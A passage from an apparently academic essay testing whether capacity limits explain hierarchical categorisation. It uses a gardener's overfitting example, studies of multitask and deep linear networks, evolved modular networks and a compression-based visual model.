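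Broad categories ignore real differences between plants, but their averages are based on more plants. With a single category, ignoring those differences adds 4² + 2² + 1² = 21 to her average squared error, and estimating the average from a limited sample adds 100/(8m). With eight categories, the first error is zero and the second is 100/m. The table shows the sum of these two errors, excluding unpredictable variation between individual plants.

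| Plants measured per variety | One category | Two families | Four groups | Eight varieties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 24.1 | 11.3 | 13.5 | 25.0 |
| 20 | 21.6 | 6.3 | 3.5 | 5.0 |
| 100 | 21.1 | 5.3 | 1.5 | 1.0 |

If the gardener has measured one to six plants per variety, the best categories are the families. From seven to just under 50 plants, they are the groups, and above 50, the varieties. She moves through three nested levels as she measures more plants, without any limit on her capacity. She could easily remember eight averages, but with few measurements they would mostly reflect chance, a problem statisticians call overfitting.

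Mohlin (2014), in *Optimal categorization*, proves general results of this kind. The best category is larger when individual outcomes are noisier, and smaller when the true averages differ more, when there are more past observations, and when objects of that kind are common. In the same year, Nabil Al-Najjar and Mallesh Pai reached a similar conclusion for decision-makers who can follow finer rules but choose coarse ones to avoid overfitting. *Categorization and Coordination* also finds that coarse categories can give the best predictions when a person has few past experiences. Jehiel and Mohlin (2025), in *Categorization in Games*, apply the same trade-off to players' beliefs about their opponents, requiring each category to have enough observations that are similar enough to one another.

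Lumping rare things together doesn't distinguish these accounts from a limit on capacity. In *A Categorical Model of Cognition and Biased Decision Making*, Fryer and Jackson (2008) study a learner with a limited number of categories, which also tends to lump rare types together. In the example from Caplin and colleagues, a penalty on information caused the seven unlikely options to be lumped together.

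The risk of overfitting scarce data makes hard groups the best choice only for a learner who has to choose between categories and use their plain averages. With 20 plants per variety, the gardener's best categories leave an error of 3.5. If she knew roughly how large each kind of difference tends to be, she could move each variety's average part of the way towards its group's average, and the group's towards the family's, which would reduce the error to 2.9. She would then use the whole tree at once without merging anything. Being restricted to plain category averages might itself reflect limited capacity.

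Categories can also help a learner fill in missing knowledge. In Peski's model (*Prior Symmetry, Similarity-Based Reasoning, and Endogenous Categorization*), a learner predicts that an object has some property because another member of its category has it. Categorisation is an optimal way to make these predictions if the learner has no prior reason to treat the objects or properties differently.

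Changing the payoffs would help to distinguish the effects of scarce data from those of a penalty on information. Multiplying every payoff by ten has the same effect on the best policy as multiplying β by ten, so the actions of an agent penalized for using information should generally depend more closely on the state. The gardener's best categories would stay the same, because both sources of error would grow tenfold. Extra measurements would refine her categories without changing an agent's penalty for using them.

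### Several tasks at once

A learner may also organise what it knows so that it can use it for many purposes. In 2023, Jeffrey Johnston and Stefano Fusi trained neural networks to sort stimuli that varied along several hidden features, which were mixed together in the input. Each task divided the stimuli into two classes by a simple rule about the features. Networks that learned several tasks developed what they call abstract representations, in which each feature changes the network's activity in its own consistent direction. These representations let the networks learn new tasks from few examples. The same kind of representation appeared with reinforcement learning as well as ordinary training on correct answers.

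Geometry shows why multiple tasks might have this effect. Two features can be drawn as the axes of a map, with each task a straight line through the centre that separates "yes" from "no". If the lines are random, two stimuli at an angle of 36 degrees get the same answer in 80 per cent of tasks, and two at right angles do so in half. The answers to many tasks therefore nearly reproduce the map. Preserving the map therefore helps a network produce all those answers, while a network with a single task can treat all the stimuli on one side of the line alike.

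"Abstract" here means something other than a grouping of states. Extra tasks make the learner keep more distinctions, since one line divides the map into two groups and five lines divide it into ten.

Under a fixed penalty on information, adding tasks can have the opposite effect, making an agent merge situations it would otherwise have told apart. The two-task agent keeps to its shared action until β reaches about 1.80, while an agent with four equally likely tasks, each with its own specialised action, would do so until β reaches about 4.5. The comparison with Johnston and Fusi's networks isn't exact, because they answered all their tasks about each stimulus, whereas the agent faces one task at a time. But an experimenter could vary the number of tasks in both settings and check whether the learner merges states or arranges them more neatly.

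### Broad distinctions learned first

The order in which a network learns can also produce levels of abstraction. In 2019, Andrew Saxe, James McClelland and Surya Ganguli analysed deep linear networks, whose layers only multiply and add, to explain why children tend to learn broad distinctions before fine ones.

Consider a network that learns three properties of each of four living things:

| | Shared by all | Shared by the pair | Its own |
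|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | Grows | Moves | Flies |
| Salmon | Grows | Moves | Swims |
| Oak | Grows | Has roots | Has bark |
| Rose | Grows | Has roots | Has petals |

Singular value decomposition breaks a table of items and properties into independent patterns and gives the strength of each. Counting shared properties gives the strengths here. The canary has three properties, and it shares two of them with the salmon and one with each plant. The pattern common to all four items has a squared strength of 3 + 2 + 1 + 1 = 7. The contrast between animals and plants has a squared strength of 3 + 2 − 1 − 1 = 3. The contrasts between canary and salmon and between oak and rose each have a squared strength of 3 − 2 = 1. The strengths, called singular values, are the square roots of these numbers, about 2.65, 1.73 and 1.

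In a network with one hidden layer, the learned strength of a pattern, a, is the product of a weight in each layer. Each weight changes at a speed proportional to the other, so learning starts slowly when both are small. If the two weights start out equal, the strength follows

da/dt = 2a(s − a)

where s is the singular value. The pattern at first grows exponentially at a rate of 2s, so stronger patterns pull ahead. If every pattern starts at 0.001, the common pattern is half learned after 1.5 units of time, the animal–plant contrast after 2.2 and the two fine contrasts after 3.5. At time 2.5, the network has learned 77 per cent of the difference between animals and plants, but only 13 per cent of the difference between a canary and a salmon.

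A network without a hidden layer follows da/dt = s − a instead. At any moment it has learned the same fraction of every pattern, so it doesn't learn the broad distinctions first. The sequence therefore requires a hidden layer as well as a hierarchy in the data. It is also temporary, because both networks eventually learn everything in the table.

A capacity limit would produce similar levels from the same table. If the hidden layer has one unit, the best network gives all four items the same description. With two units, it separates animals from plants but treats the canary and the salmon identically. Four units are enough for all the distinctions. A network that confuses canaries with salmon may therefore have too few units or too little training. A researcher could find out which by training it for longer with the same number of units.

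### Charging for connections

In 2016, Henok Mengistu and colleagues simulated the evolution of small neural networks that had to solve logic problems. Networks selected only for performance did not become hierarchical, even when the problem was hierarchical. When selection also favored fewer connections, the networks evolved modules built from smaller modules, performed better and adapted faster to new problems.

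The experiment manipulated a limited resource, wiring, and found that hierarchy depended on it. This is stronger causal evidence than most of the evidence for the capacity thesis, though that thesis concerns a different resource. The result also counts against the view that a hierarchical world is enough by itself to produce hierarchy.

A penalty on wiring can favour a hierarchy even when a penalty on information does not. Suppose a network must compute whether an odd number of its 64 inputs are on. In one standard design, each of 64 hidden units receives every input and feeds a single output, which takes 4,160 connections. A tree design instead compares the inputs in pairs, then compares the results in pairs, and so on until one result remains. It needs 63 circuits of six connections each, or 378 connections in all. A penalty on connections therefore strongly favours the tree, but a penalty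 on I(W;A) favours neither design, because both give the same answers and so have the same information rate.

The hierarchy in these networks is also in how the parts connect, which differs from nested groups of states. The tree compresses at each stage by merging pairs of inputs that require the same answer. But the groups come from the order in which it combines the inputs, and pairing them differently would work just as well.

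### Compression through eleven layers

In *Efficient coding along the visual hierarchy*, Passi, Robinson and Bonner (2026) tested whether compression alone could produce a hierarchy of visual features. Their network has eleven layers. Each layer uses nine fixed filters to multiply the number of channels by nine, then keeps only the combinations of channels that vary most across natural images. The last layer reduces 4,608 channels to 256. The network learns one layer at a time, without labels or a task.

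After the network had processed 10,000 images, its early layers responded to edges and colours and its later ones to textures, shapes and objects. Passi and colleagues then showed people two sets of pictures, one that strongly activated a channel in the last layer and one that activated it in the opposite direction. People decided which set a third set resembled. They were right 87 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent when the channels came from an untrained network of the same design and 96 per cent when they came from a network trained on a million labelled images. People recognised the features of the most variable channels fastest.

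When only the last layer learned to compress and the others stayed untrained, accuracy fell to 60 per cent, so compressing step by step is important for learning features that people recognise. But Passi and colleagues built the eleven layers into the model, and they describe the stages of expansion and compression as computational scaffolding. They also halved the resolution at every other layer, so later layers would have covered larger areas of the picture regardless of what they learned.

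The trained and untrained networks had the same number of channels, so the difference between them does not show that tighter limits produce more levels. It shows that what a network keeps when it compresses matters. Testing the effect of tighter limits would require changing the number of channels while keeping the images and layers the same. The features also form a hierarchy because each layer builds on the one before, and a network can have such a hierarchy without sorting pictures into nested groups.

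Like Saxe's networks, this one prioritizes the strongest patterns in its data. Passi and colleagues draw on a theory of efficient coding in which higher visual areas prioritize strong patterns because they have too few examples to estimate weaker features accurately. The scarce resource in this theory is data, which raises the question of what should count as a capacity limit.

### What counts as a capacity limit

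A defender of the thesis could count some of these rival explanations as special cases of it, since Genewein and Braun treat small samples and noisy signals as information limits. The gardener faces such a limit because measuring 20 plants per variety gives her at most about 0.24 bits of information about the difference between two varieties in a group, however she analyzes the data.

But if the world state is the variety in front of her, she lacks information about her environment, which Arumugam and colleagues write as E, and this isn't a limit on I(W;A). She can read the label on each plant. If the eight varieties are equally common, using a separate prediction for each takes 3 bits and using the four groups takes 2, and she prefers the groups even when nothing restricts her to 2 bits. Counting small samples as a capacity limit therefore changes what the limit applies to.

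Noise fits the definition better. If the labels are smudged, her predictions can depend on the variety only through what she can read, so the smudges limit I(W;A). But the size of the limit doesn't determine the groups, since the two hunting animals described earlier had the same information rate but confused different things.

The thesis applies much more widely if capacity includes data, training time and connections. It then becomes the claim that agents group situations when something they need is scarce, which covers the shop, the gardener, the half-trained network and the evolved networks. The table of living things gives this shared explanation some support, since too few units and too little training hide the same distinctions there.

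Stated this broadly, the thesis rules out very little. Every real agent has finite data, time and wiring, so any coarse grouping would count in its favour. If people's groups stayed the same under a shorter deadline, a defender could say that some other resource was the scarce one. It doesn't even predict the direction of some changes. Higher stakes should make distinctions finer if the agent trades reward against the amount of information it uses, but leave them unchanged if data are scarce. A penalty on connections can reorganise a network without changing its behaviour.

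The narrow version, in which capacity limits how closely actions can depend on the state, is easier to falsify. It predicts the shift towards the safe key that Liu and Gershman found under shorter deadlines. That shift is hard to explain by scarce data, extra tasks or a change in the world, but the experiment included only one coarse response. A stronger test would offer responses at several levels and vary both the deadline and the number of training examples. If a limit on I(W;A) sets the level, even well-trained people should choose coarser responses when they have to hurry. Extra examples should make responses finer under the same deadline if the level is instead set by scarce data.
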